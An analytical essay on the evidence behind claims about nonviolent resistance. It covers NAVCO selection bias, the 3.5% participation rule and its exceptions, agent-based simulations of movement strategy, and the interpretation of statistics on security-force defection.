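A movement that brings down a government will appear in history books, but one that police break up in its first week without killing anyone may not. Stephan and Chenoweth called this bias towards success the major limitation of their study.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, traced the problem to the sources. One of the main sources for the nonviolent list was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, so it covered mostly successes. Another was a bibliography of works in English that emphasized British examples. The armed campaigns came from more systematic lists of wars.

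Dworschak also summarises earlier criticism of NAVCO. In 2015 Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought the dataset should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that some cases were missing, as is common in the first version of a dataset, but that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria for inclusion. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the dataset left out failed nonviolent revolutions and successful violent ones, and that both omissions made nonviolence look more successful.

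A handful of omissions could not close the gap. The dataset has 106 primarily nonviolent campaigns (Chenoweth and Schock 2017, *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*), and a 53% success rate means that about 56 of them succeeded. Adding Lehoucq's eleven would lower the rate to about 50%. If five other regions were each missing as many campaigns, with the same share of successes, it would fall to about 43%. Lowering it to 26%, which would close the gap, would take about 110 unrecorded failures, more than the number of nonviolent campaigns on the list. In a similar test in their book, Chenoweth and Stephan supposed that half of the violent campaigns had really been failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not succeed more often.

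But this arithmetic doesn't account for other differences between the campaigns, such as the strength of the governments they faced. Chenoweth and Stephan's book adjusts for such differences in eight regression models. Dworschak reproduced them and found that nonviolence had no statistically significant effect in three. The book marks those three estimates with asterisks for statistical significance, but the asterisks refer to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants.

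Dworschak then took the most detailed model in which the effect was still significant, which covered only the 134 campaigns with complete enough data. He added failures from a pool of 28 real nonviolent campaigns that had failed but were not in the model, and filled in their missing data with statistical estimates. Adding a single failure was usually enough to make the effect insignificant.

That is less damaging than it sounds, because the original estimate had a p-value of about 0.07 and the cut-off was 0.1, so a small change could push it over. When Dworschak repeatedly redrew the sample at random, nonviolence had a positive effect in 93% of the draws. The model also compares campaigns of equal size, although nonviolence is supposed to help mainly by attracting more people. Without the adjustment for size, it took more than seven extra failures to overturn the result in one model and more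 than 17 in another. Dworschak warns that this version may credit nonviolence with the effect of a popular cause, which could both attract a crowd and make nonviolent methods practical. He concludes that the statistics establish neither that nonviolence is more effective nor that it fails to work.

Chenoweth and Stephan's main reply to the charge of bias is that the data also omit many armed campaigns that governments defeated early. This is fair, because a rebellion that ends after 200 deaths would not be in the database of civil wars. Dahl and colleagues looked for small events outside the main datasets and found about 2.3 times as many country-years with violent attacks outside civil wars as inside them, and about 2.1 times as many with civil unrest outside NAVCO campaigns as inside. So the datasets don't seem to miss more unarmed activity than armed activity. But the check doesn't cover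 how the small events ended, and many of them were probably not attempts to bring down a government.

Failed campaigns missing from the data probably don't explain the whole gap between nonviolent and violent campaigns. But 53% is too high as an estimate of a new movement's chances, because it is the success rate of movements that grew large enough for historians to notice. If secret police stop a movement by arresting its ten organisers before their first march, NAVCO has no record of it. Chenoweth and Kang, in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, have since gathered 2,734 campaigns from 1955 to 2018, including campaigns for reform. They include only campaigns with more than a week of activity and at least 1,000 participants, so the ten organisers would be missing from that dataset too.

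### Movements choose the methods that suit them

Even a complete list would not show that a violent movement could double its chances of success by putting down its weapons. Dahl and colleagues argue that movements choose the method they expect to work. A nonviolent campaign needs a great many participants to hurt a government, whereas a few hundred armed people can be costly and hard to defeat. A movement against a dictator whom nearly everyone hates can fill the capital with protesters, so it does well to stay nonviolent, but one on behalf of a small minority in a border province can't draw such crowds whatever methods it uses.

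A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 popular movements each have a 60% chance of success and 100 unpopular ones each have a 20% chance, whichever method they use. If 80 of the popular movements and 20 of the unpopular ones choose nonviolence, 52% of the nonviolent campaigns will succeed. Of the other 100 movements, which take up arms, 28% will succeed. Those figures are very close to Stephan and Chenoweth's, although the choice of method has no effect in the example.

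Real movements sort themselves roughly this way. Dahl and colleagues found that the median country with a nonviolent campaign had an urban population of 16.5 million, compared with 5.2 million for countries in civil war. Only 13 nonviolent campaigns in sovereign states were about territory. Fewer than 10% of campaigns in independent states switched between violent and nonviolent methods, so we can rarely observe the same movement trying both.

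The first of Chenoweth and Stephan's two answers is that nonviolence still has a large advantage when only campaigns to remove a regime are compared. This accounts for the difference between separatists and revolutionaries, but some revolutionaries are far more popular than others, and they had no measure of how popular a movement was before it chose its methods.

Their other answer comes from countries where people tried both methods. By 1980, Indonesia's army had crushed the armed resistance in East Timor, in a war that killed nearly a third of the population. Young activists began a campaign of protest in 1988, and the territory became independent in 2002. The country and the occupier were the same in both attempts, but a lot else had changed. An economic crisis and a mass uprising in Indonesia removed Suharto, the president who had ordered the invasion, and his successor came under heavy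 foreign pressure to settle the matter. The protesters deserve some of the credit for that pressure, but the same protests seem very unlikely to have freed East Timor in 1980.

This is the most serious objection to the claim that nonviolence works better, but it weakens the claim that rulers depend on their agents much less. Even if unarmed crowds win mainly when nearly everyone already hates the ruler, they have still brought down governments that had far more weapons.

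### Riots

Critics also dispute the label "nonviolent". In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley objected that many of the campaigns NAVCO classes as nonviolent included riots. Stephan and Chenoweth had acknowledged that their category covered "primarily or entirely nonviolent" campaigns, and that a single label simplifies a mixture of methods. But if rioting helped some of those campaigns win, part of their success is wrongly attributed to nonviolence.

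Chenoweth and Schock tested a related idea, that a nonviolent campaign benefits when an armed group is fighting the same government at the same time. They found no such benefit, and some evidence of indirect harm, because campaigns with an armed group alongside them had fewer participants. This doesn't settle the question about riots, because a crowd that throws stones at the police is very different from a guerrilla army and may have no connection with any armed group. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, by Chenoweth and Shay, reports that incidental violence has become more common in recent nonviolent campaigns, so the objection matters more now than it did for the original data. *Days of Rage*, by Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis, introduced a later version of NAVCO that records more than 100,000 separate actions in 21 countries between 1991 and 2012. With data like these, researchers can at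 least separate a campaign's strikes from its riots.

Riots also make it harder to tell whether refusal brought a regime down. A crowd that burns police stations may win because the police have run away or are too few to hold the streets, even though those officers might have been willing to obey to the end. In a dataset with one label for the whole campaign, their defeat can look the same as a refusal.

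### The fall in success rates

Campaigns have been losing more often. The figures below come from different versions of the data.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | Stephan and Chenoweth |
| 1990s | 65% | Harvard Magazine |
| Since 2010 | below 34% | Harvard Magazine |

*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) counts 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46%. This rate is consistent with the other three figures because it averages the best decade on record with one of the worst.

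Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, has said that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of around a third unless the lab was counting something narrower. Movements that demand democracy may do worse than others. Or the lab may have counted a movement as defeated if it removed a ruler but another autocrat took over, which could be at least a limited success under NAVCO's rules.

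The versions of NAVCO also differ in coverage. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists one that covers 1945 to 2014 and another that covers 1900 to 2019. The latest version runs to 2021 and has 627 campaigns, according to *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)*, the Ash Center's notice for an online event at Harvard. That is nearly twice the original 323, although it covers only 15 more years.

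Some of the decline may come from better records. If historians overlooked many failed movements in earlier decades, and phones and social media now make such movements hard to miss, the recorded success rate would fall even if movements' real chances stayed the same. The way unfinished campaigns are counted may also make recent years look worse. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any campaign still under way in 2006 as a failure, and if later versions of the data treat their final year the same way, some of those failures may yet become successes. The decline is also measured from the 1990s, a favorable decade for protesters. According to Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, international pressure for democracy and human rights in those years made it harder for unpopular regimes to repress them.

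Chenoweth considered whether the fall might be a statistical effect of the number of campaigns, since there have been more in the past 25 years than in the previous 100. Chenoweth rejected this because armed campaigns have also become less successful, even as their number has fallen. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the success rate of armed campaigns since 2010 at 8%. The decline in armed campaigns' success is good evidence of a real change, because wars have long been well recorded and better reporting can't explain much of the drop. But the two kinds of campaign may be failing for different reasons. Thaler points out that rebels lost much of their foreign support after the Cold War. Nonviolent movements had never depended on such support to the same degree.

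Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments' control of information, the criminalisation of protest and campaigners' growing reliance on street demonstrations alone, but gives more weight to a fall in defections among regime supporters, especially the security forces. If that is right, rulers had begun to overcome refusal well before they had machines that could replace soldiers.

None of these success rates covers the protests of 2024 to 2026. Thaler lists Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar as countries where youth-led protests have recently toppled governments, and Chenoweth and Cebul describe several of the same cases. In Bangladesh, the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, and the outrage forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee in August. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. A list of fallen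 governments has the same bias as the early histories, so it can't show whether the decline has ended.

Several of these cases will also be hard to classify. Morocco's young protesters wanted better schools and hospitals and did not ask to abolish the monarchy, so theirs was not a maximalist campaign under NAVCO's rules. In Nepal, rioters took over a peaceful march, and the next day a crowd burned down the parliament. In Madagascar, an army coup removed the government that protesters had opposed, and the army then formed the new one.

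### Whether obedient soldiers would have saved the regime

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. Each campaign is a single observation, and a defection counts if it happened at any time before the campaign ended. Soldiers may have deserted because they could see that the ruler was about to fall. In that case the dataset would still link defection with success, even though the ruler would have fallen anyway.

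In the Philippines in 1986, as in Algeria in 2019, the causes of the ruler's fall are hard to separate. After Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a disputed election, his opponent Corazon Aquino led a rally of two million people, and a general strike and a run on state-controlled banks followed. Part of the army rebelled, and unarmed civilians surrounded the rebels' barracks to shield them from loyal troops. The US government, which had grown weary of Marcos, flew him to Hawaii. The NAVCO data can show that the campaign was large, that soldiers defected and that Marcos fell, but not whether he would have survived if the whole army had obeyed him.

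About 48% of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection by the security forces, but this doesn't show that obedience makes little difference. Some of those rulers may have held back the order to fire because they expected their troops to refuse it. Every regime in the data also relied on human soldiers and police, so there are no cases of a ruler whose forces were unable to refuse.

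## How many people must act

NAVCO records whether security forces defected during a campaign, but not how many soldiers or officials refused. It also records how many people joined the campaign, and Chenoweth used those figures to estimate how large a movement has had to be to succeed. Almost no government has survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5% of the population, a finding known as the 3.5% rule.

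### What the rule states

In 1995 the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5% of a population could topple a government. He thought no opposition could mobilise more than that, because most people would leave the risks to others. Chenoweth tested the idea on the NAVCO data and presented the result in a 2013 TEDx talk. The forum post *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* reproduces Chenoweth's claim that no campaign had failed after achieving "the active and sustained participation of just 3.5% of the population".

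The data measure peak participation, which is narrower than sustained participation. The figure is the number of people at a campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration, according to Chenoweth's explanation, reproduced by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. For armed campaigns, it is the largest number of fighters. If 2% of the population march on Monday and a different 2% march on Friday, peak participation is 2%, although 4% have marched.

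The rule also covers only maximalist campaigns, not campaigns for reform. Popular accounts soon left out this limit. *The '3.5% rule'*, a widely read BBC article (Robson, 2019), claimed that protests on this scale had never failed to bring about change. "Change" could include a new climate policy, and climate campaigners adopted 3.5% as a target, but the data contain no campaigns for goals like theirs.

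Chenoweth set out the rule's limits in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, a short paper first issued in April 2020. The figure describes a sample of past movements and doesn't guarantee success. Most successful nonviolent movements involved less than 3.5% of the population. Momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as size, and a movement often needs them before it can reach that size. Chenoweth calls the rule a tendency rather than a law because Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak.

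In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people, too many to gather in one place, so a "single event" there would have to be many marches on the same day. Mongolia had about 2.2 million people in 1990, so 3.5% would have been about 77,000. Its democracy movement won with less than 1%, or fewer than 22,000 people.

### How much a perfect record proves

The 3.5% rule depends on very few campaigns. Chenoweth's examples include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic, the fall of communism in Albania, Georgia's Rose Revolution and Lebanon's Cedar Revolution. The original NAVCO data contain about 56 successful nonviolent campaigns, and no failed or armed campaign in the data reached 3.5%. Chenoweth says most successful nonviolent movements also stayed below that level. If that is true of these 56, the original rule is based on at most 27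 campaigns.

If governments survive one in ten campaigns of this size, the chance that 27 in a row would succeed is 0.9 to the power of 27, or about 6%. The chance is about 12% for 20 campaigns and about 35% for ten. Twenty successes in a row would therefore not be very surprising even with a 10% failure rate. By the usual 5% standard of statistical evidence, such a run rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

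This calculation overstates the evidence for the rule because it treats the campaigns as independent. Three of the five examples above were part of the collapse of communism between 1989 and 1991. The protesters in all three benefited from the same crisis in the Soviet bloc, so their victories are weaker evidence than three victories in unrelated countries would be.

### Brunei and the other exceptions

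In December 1962, an armed revolt broke out in Brunei, a small sultanate under British protection. The rebels opposed a plan to bring Brunei into the new federation of Malaysia. The sultan asked Britain for help, and British troops sent from Singapore soon put the revolt down. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), Chenoweth told the economist Paul Krugman that about 4,000 people had taken part, or roughly 4% of the population.

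Brunei is a poor test of a claim about crowds. On those figures, 3.5% of the population was about 3,500 people, so with a few hundred fewer rebels the revolt would not have been an exception. And 4,000 fighters put a government in a very different position from a million people on strike. But the case does show a weakness in the data. The revolt failed, and it happened in the middle of the period the original dataset covers. If no failed campaign in that dataset reached 3.5%, the dataset either omitted Brunei or gave it a lower figure.

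Iraq may be another exception from the same period. In *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (2022), Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks mention reports that over a million people, more than 8% of the population, joined protests to topple Saddam Hussein in 1991. He stayed in power. Chenoweth usually names only Bahrain and Brunei as exceptions. If Iraq is a third, and as many as 27 other campaigns passed the threshold and won, governments have survived three of 30 such campaigns, or 10%.

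Chenoweth told Krugman that Bahrain and Brunei were unusual because both were small monarchies with powerful foreign allies. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain specifically to avoid defections. This explanation of both failures is reasonable, but it implies that crowd size matters less than whether the ruler can find soldiers who will obey.

### Why a large crowd need not be the cause

A crowd of this size disrupts the economy and prompts defections, and it also shows that the movement has wide public sympathy and helps it win more, according to the Commons Library's summary of Chenoweth's work.

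But people also decide whether to march by judging how weak the regime is. Suppose that 40 regimes face protests and that, whatever the size of the crowds, the 20 weakest will fall within a year and the other 20 will survive. If people can tell which regimes are weak and come out in huge numbers only against those, every campaign above 3.5% will succeed. The rule would fit the data perfectly, even though a movement facing one of the strong regimes would still fail if it doubled its turnout.

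A campaign's peak size can also overstate how many people it took to make soldiers or police refuse, because some people may join only after the refusal. In the threshold models, one refusal makes the next more likely, and a soldier's refusal can encourage civilians as well as other soldiers. If the police stop shooting on Tuesday and a million people come out on Wednesday, the dataset will show a winning campaign with a very high peak, even though the police gave way to a smaller crowd. The million marchers may still have made the victory certain.

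Butcher and Pinckney (2022), in *Friday on my mind*, tested how protest size affects government concessions by using Fridays in predominantly Muslim countries, when protests are larger but the government is no weaker. In both datasets they used, NAVCO 3.0 and a separate record of mass protest in autocracies, the extra protesters who came because it was Friday made concessions less likely.

They suggest that governments respond to surprise. A ruler expects a large crowd on a Friday and learns little from it, but he would learn from the same crowd on a Tuesday that he has misjudged the country. That fits the threshold models, in which news of unexpected opposition can start a cascade. The result is weaker evidence against the 3.5% rule than it may seem, because it concerns concessions to particular protests, not the fall of governments. Friday is also part of the weekend in many of these countries,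 so a government may be slower to concede that day because its offices are shut. Still, the study casts doubt on the idea that each additional marcher adds pressure.

Crowd estimates are rough, too. In a country of 40 million, 3.5% is 1.4 million people. If observers' estimates of a march range from one million to two million, the campaign could have reached anything from 2.5% to 5%. In *The Physics of Dissent*, a post about their research, Chenoweth and Margherita Belgioioso put the number of active protesters in Sudan in 2019 at around a million, a little over 2% of the population. Yet Chenoweth has also cited Sudan's uprising as one that fits the rule. A later and larger march may explain the difference. The errors may also depend on who won, since a movement that wins can publicise its own estimate of the crowd, while a government that survives can publicise a much lower one.

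Even an accurate threshold might not last. Dahl et al. (2026), in *Only a moment in time*, found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time, so the percentage that was enough in 1989 may be too low now. Chenoweth has also cautioned that nobody knows whether the 3.5% rule will hold once movements aim for it. Earlier movements reached that level through years of organising, and a movement that filled the streets through social media alone might have as many marchers but far fewer supporters behind them. Krugman compared this to economics, where patterns in the data tend to stop holding once people notice them.

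The rule became a slogan in the United States soon after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that activists treated it as "kind of a golden rule". Organisers of the Hands Off protests that April adopted 3.5% as their goal and said change was inevitable at that level. The No Kings protests drew an estimated four to six million people in June, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the population, and nearly seven million in October, or about 2%. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, cited more than 300 cases in which 3.5% of the population or less had brought transformative change. That looks like a misreading, because the original dataset contained only 323 campaigns, including armed ones, and only about 113 fully succeeded. A few days after the October marches, Chenoweth told Krugman that the figure was hopeful but "not a magic number".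 Chenoweth also distinguished a day of protest from civil resistance, which includes strikes, boycotts and long-term organising, and noted that many voters still support elected governments that undermine democracy.

### How small movements win

Most successful movements stayed below 3.5%, so something other than size must explain their success. In *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum* (2019), Chenoweth and Belgioioso proposed that a movement can make up for small crowds by protesting more often. They borrowed the formula for momentum from physics, multiplying mass (the number of participants) by velocity (the number of protest events in a week). A movement that brings out 50,000 people six times in a week has a momentum of 300,000, compared with 200,000 for a movement that brings out 200,000 people once.

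In a study of African countries between 1990 and 2014, greater momentum went with a greater chance that the leader would leave office irregularly, for example through a coup or an uprising. A week of daily protests plausibly exhausts the police and keeps shops closed, which a single march does not. But people may also protest more often when they see that a leader is about to fall, so momentum, like peak participation, may be partly a result of the leader's weakness rather than a cause of it.

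Chenoweth and colleagues took up a different possibility in 2022, that small movements win by choosing whom to influence. They built a computer simulation in which civilians, activists, police and "pillars", meaning the elites on whom the regime depends, occupy spaces on a 40-by-40 grid. Each of them responds only to what happens within four spaces. A civilian joins the protests if

grievance × peer pressure > cost of joining + a small fixed threshold.

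People feel more grievance when they suffer more hardship or when the government has less legitimacy. Peer pressure rises with the number of protesters nearby. The deterrent to protesting depends on the chance of arrest and on how cautious the person is. Police may arrest or kill protesters, but each killing cuts the government's remaining legitimacy by 1%, so 50 killings would reduce it to about 60% of its starting value.

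In the simulation, a police officer or pillar defects when protesters make up a large enough share of the people within range, and the movement wins when enough pillars have defected. This is why a small movement can win. Ten protesters are only 1% of a population of 1,000, but if they all gather around a pillar who has 40 people within range, they make up 25% of that group.

The researchers adjusted the simulation to match 110 real nonviolent campaigns against national governments between 1945 and 2014 and then varied what the activists did. Persuading recruits to protest at once, or keeping them committed between protests, helped movements that grew large but didn't help those that stayed small. Sending activists towards the pillars helped small movements most.

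| What activists do | Success on average | Success with a peak of 0.1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 48% | about 20% |
| Move to the nearest pillar | 68% | about 50% |
| Seek out the least loyal pillar | 88% | about 85% |

At very high participation the choice made almost no difference, because there were protesters around nearly every pillar anyway.

These percentages come from a simulation, not from comparing real campaigns that targeted waverers with campaigns that did not, so they do not estimate what real movements would gain. The researchers assumed that protest close to a pillar makes the pillar defect, and the simulation works out what follows if activists exploit this. The simulated regime takes no steps to prevent defections, such as paying its supporters more. The activists in the last row also know exactly how loyal each pillar within range is, although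 people under a repressive regime take care to hide their loyalties. Chenoweth and colleagues acknowledge that their best strategy is unrealistic without good intelligence.

If the security forces are unlikely to defect, Chenoweth now advises movements to focus on business elites and other "wobbly" supporters of the regime, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth's lab has also been studying whether AI tools could help movements find weak spots among a regime's allies. A ruler could use the same information to dismiss wavering allies before anyone approached them.

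### How many insiders must refuse

No equivalent of the 3.5% rule exists for the number of insiders who must stop cooperating. To match the historical record, Chenoweth and colleagues had to vary the share of pillars needed for victory between 1% and 80% across runs of their simulation. They contrast two Arab Spring uprisings to explain this variation. Tunisia's president fell in 2011 after business elites, labour organisations, lawyers, doctors and senior security officers defected. In Egypt a few weeks later, the decisive defection came from the army alone.

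The number of people who must act can be tiny. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at night. Trade unions called people to the parliament and threatened a general strike, and Chenoweth told Krugman that this was enough to convince the generals and others around Yoon that the plan would not work. Yoon withdrew the order within hours. Impeaching him took 200 of the parliament's 300 votes. The opposition had 192, so it needed eight members of Yoon's party. The first attempt failed because nearly all of the party's members stayed away, but a week later enough of them voted to impeach him. By comparison, 3.5% of South Korea's population is about 1.8 million people.

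South Korea was a democracy whose parliament and courts could remove a president by vote. Where a ruler can ignore such votes, the number of refusals needed depends on how many more soldiers he has than he needs. Suppose a ruler has ten battalions of 500 soldiers in his capital and needs three to clear a crowd from the main square. He can still clear it if seven refuse, so eight must refuse to stop him. If protesters then fill squares all over the city and strikers occupy the railway yards, he may need nine battalions, and two refusals are enough to defeat him. Those two battalions have 1,000 soldiers, and if the soldiers simply follow their officers, only the two commanders need to decide to refuse. By comparison, 3.5% of a population of 40 million is 1.4 million people.

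A larger crowd can therefore reduce the number of insiders who have to refuse, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the ruler. This would explain why large campaigns usually win, even if there is nothing special about 3.5%. The percentage needed would depend on how widely the protests spread and how many troops the ruler could spare. A ruler with few reliable troops might fall to a very small movement, as Mongolia's did.

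A ruler can also use foreign troops to raise the number of battalions that must refuse before repression fails. If an ally lends him five battalions that are certain to obey, he has 15 and still needs nine, so seven of his own ten must refuse instead of two. If commanders wait for others to refuse first, seven refusals are much less likely than two. He could get the same protection by raising new units at home, if he could trust the people in them.

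## Statistical studies of defection by security forces

Defection by soldiers and police presumably helps campaigns win, because a ruler who is even one battalion short of what he needs to clear his capital is in serious trouble. The best-known estimate of the effect is that a nonviolent campaign is 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defect.

### Where the figure of 46 comes from

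The claim that defections make nonviolent campaigns "forty-six times more likely to succeed" comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article. Their estimate of 46.51 is from a regression on 94 nonviolent campaigns, which adjusts for factors such as foreign support, sanctions and how democratic the government was. The regression compares full successes with failures and leaves out limited successes. Like their estimate of 6.39 for campaigns that governments met with violence, 46.51 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

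If a campaign without defections had a 20% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46.51 would raise that chance to 92%, which is 4.6 times as high, not 46 times. A 50% chance would rise to 98%, which is less than double, and a 2% chance would rise to 49%, which is about 24 times as high.

The raw counts limit how much more often campaigns with a large-scale defection could have succeeded. About 56 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns in the original data succeeded. About 52% of those, or 29, had a defection, and the other 27 did not. Since at least 29 campaigns had a defection, at most 77 lacked one, so at least 35% of the campaigns without a defection succeeded. Even if every campaign with a defection succeeded, their success rate would be only 2.9 times that of the rest. The regression adjusts for differences that these counts ignore, but 46 is clearly a very misleading guide to how much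 more often campaigns with defections won.

The estimate is also imprecise. Stephan and Chenoweth printed no confidence interval for it, only asterisks to show that the p-value was below 0.01. If the p-value was just under 0.01, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 46.51 would run from about 2.5 to about 860. The actual interval may be narrower, but ratios this large usually depend on a handful of cases. As a simplified example, if the 50 campaigns without full success all failed and only one of them had defections, the odds of success would be 29 to 1 with defections and 27 to 49 without, a ratio of 53. If a historian decided that a second failed campaign had defections, the ratio would fall to 26.

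Stephan and Chenoweth's other estimates were much smaller. Among 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that governments met with violence, the odds of success were 4.4 times as high where security forces defected. Among 173 violent campaigns, the odds ratio was 2.1, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that nonviolent campaigns benefit more from pressure inside the country, and violent ones from foreign sanctions and aid. That is plausible, but if the confidence interval around the nonviolent estimate of 46.51 is nearly as wide as it could be, defection might help both kinds of campaign about equally.

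### Soldiers who leave because the ruler is falling

None of these estimates shows that defections brought rulers down. Suppose that soldiers have no effect on the outcome and desert only when they are almost sure that a ruler will fall. They would still desert many of the rulers who fall and hardly any who survive, which is the pattern that produced the ratio of 53 above.

Political scientists call it bandwagoning when security forces defect because they expect the government to lose. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, cites Sharon Nepstad's account of East Germany in 1989, where Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene spurred large-scale defections. The security forces could infer from his decision that their government would probably lose. But losing Soviet protection also weakened the government directly, so it might have fallen even if its police had stayed loyal.

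Soldiers who defect because they expect a ruler to fall may still cause his fall, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* similarly treats defections as both a reaction to an uprising's likely success and a contribution to it. Some rulers would have fallen even if their soldiers had stayed. To learn how much defection matters, researchers would have to know how many fallen rulers would otherwise have survived.

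Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, in its peak year, so their data can't show whether soldiers left before or after the ruler's position became hopeless. Adding more years would not help much, because if a ruler falls a week after his troops first refuse, annual data will usually put both events in the same year. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) found in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that widespread defection ends a nonviolent campaign fairly quickly, and that brutal repression can do the same. Violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as nonviolent campaigns on average.

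Daily records could at least put the events in order. If police refused orders while the ruler still had allies and money, and the crowd was no larger than others he had survived, their refusal would look much less like a symptom of his fall. But the order of public events can mislead. In Egypt in 2013, the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, after mass protests, so a daily record would show the crowds first and the defection afterwards. Yet openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* reports that as early as February, some senior officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve of the army ousting him.

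A better test would use something that changes soldiers' willingness to obey without otherwise affecting the ruler's chances of survival, much as Butcher and Pinckney used Fridays to study the size of crowds. Suppose that an army rotates its regiments through the capital on a timetable set years earlier. By chance, some protests will face a regiment from the capital and others a regiment from a distant province. If rulers fall more often when the local regiment is on duty, and the regiments differ only in how readily they refuse, then refusal is a cause of those falls. Researchers could also compare police stations in one city on one day. All the officers would have heard the same news about the ruler, so that news couldn't explain why only some refused. This comparison could show whether refusal lets a crowd hold a street, but not whether it brings down a government.

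### Kinds of disloyalty

Researchers have also disagreed about whether nonviolent campaigns produce more defections than violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth found no statistically significant difference, whereas Gates and colleagues reported that nonviolent tactics were much more likely to lead to defection. In *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates argue that the evidence is mixed partly because earlier measures lumped very different acts together. They compared how likely each type of act was in violent and nonviolent campaigns.

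| Act | Example | More likely when the campaign is |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Police stand by while a crowd crosses their line | Nonviolent |
| Supporting the opposition or criticising the regime in words | An officer tells a reporter that the protesters are right | Nonviolent |
| Withdrawing support from the regime | Generals announce that they will not defend the president | Nonviolent |
| Desertion | A conscript goes home | Violent |
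| Changing sides | A company joins the rebels with its weapons | Violent |

Dahl and colleagues also found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to set off large-scale shifts in loyalty. They explain the pattern by what soldiers risk when they repress, fight or leave. An officer facing an unarmed crowd is in little physical danger, but he may have to shoot someone and answer for it later. He can avoid that by standing idle. A soldier in a civil war may die even if he carries out his orders slowly, so he has more reason to leave. Unlike most riot policemen who desert, he may also have somewhere to go, since rebels often hold territory and can use a trained man with a rifle.

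A single measure of disloyalty can hide the effect of a campaign's method if nonviolence makes some disloyal acts more common and others less common. Suppose shirking occurs in 40 of 100 nonviolent campaigns and 20 of 100 violent ones, while desertion occurs in 15 of the nonviolent campaigns and 35 of the violent ones. If no campaign has both, a dataset that records only "disloyalty" will show 55 cases in each group, and a researcher will conclude that the method makes no difference.

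These results come from comparing two kinds of campaign, so they don't show that shirking is more common than desertion overall. Popular movements also tend to choose nonviolence, so soldiers may shirk because they support the movement rather than because it is nonviolent.

Shirking is probably the hardest of the five acts to record. A police unit that arrives an hour late may have delayed on purpose, or its trucks may have broken down. The records may also depend on who won. Officers who let a crowd pass have good reason to say so if the opposition takes power, and to keep quiet if the ruler stays in power. Historians would then find more shirking in successful campaigns even if it was just as common in failed ones.

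*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of such disloyalty. The data cover the years of the Arab Spring but end in 2013, so they are of limited use for testing Chenoweth's view that a fall in defections explains the recent failures of campaigns.

### Rival forces and specialised forces

A common response to the guardianship dilemma is to split the army into rival units, which political scientists call counterbalancing. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures, and suggested that this may help explain why apparently stable regimes can collapse so quickly.

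Dworschak describes why such measures might backfire. Rulers who use them promote relatives and members of their own ethnic group over better officers, and discourage units from training together. They also rotate senior officers so often that nobody supervises the troops well. The troops have more grievances, and their superiors are less likely to notice them preparing to leave. Dworschak also cites a 2016 study by Philipp Lutscher, who found that defection was more likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing than at medium ones, so more counterbalancing need not mean more defection.

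Governments also divide their forces so that each can specialise, which Dworschak calls differentiation. For example, one force trains for war against a neighbouring state and another trains to fight rebels. India has the most divided forces in his data, because it prepares for war with Pakistan while fighting several insurgencies, and its risk of a coup is low. None of its forces changed sides in the 1990s, although it faced several campaigns.

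Dworschak's other example is Tunisia. Under Habib Bourguiba, the army was well funded and its brigades trained together, while the Interior Ministry kept separate forces for unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. In 2011, the units least able to deal with huge crowds abandoned him, and other forces soon joined them or stood idle.

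Dworschak tested the idea on 928 campaign-years in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, counting only cases in which part of the security forces openly went over to the opposition. He measured how specialised a country's forces were with an index:

2√j + Σs²

Here j is the number of ground forces and s is each force's share of total personnel. A country with a single army scores 2 + 1 = 3. A country with five forces, the largest with 70% of the personnel, scores about 5. For a given number of forces, the index is higher when their sizes are unequal, because a small unit beside a large army is more likely to be a specialist than a rival.

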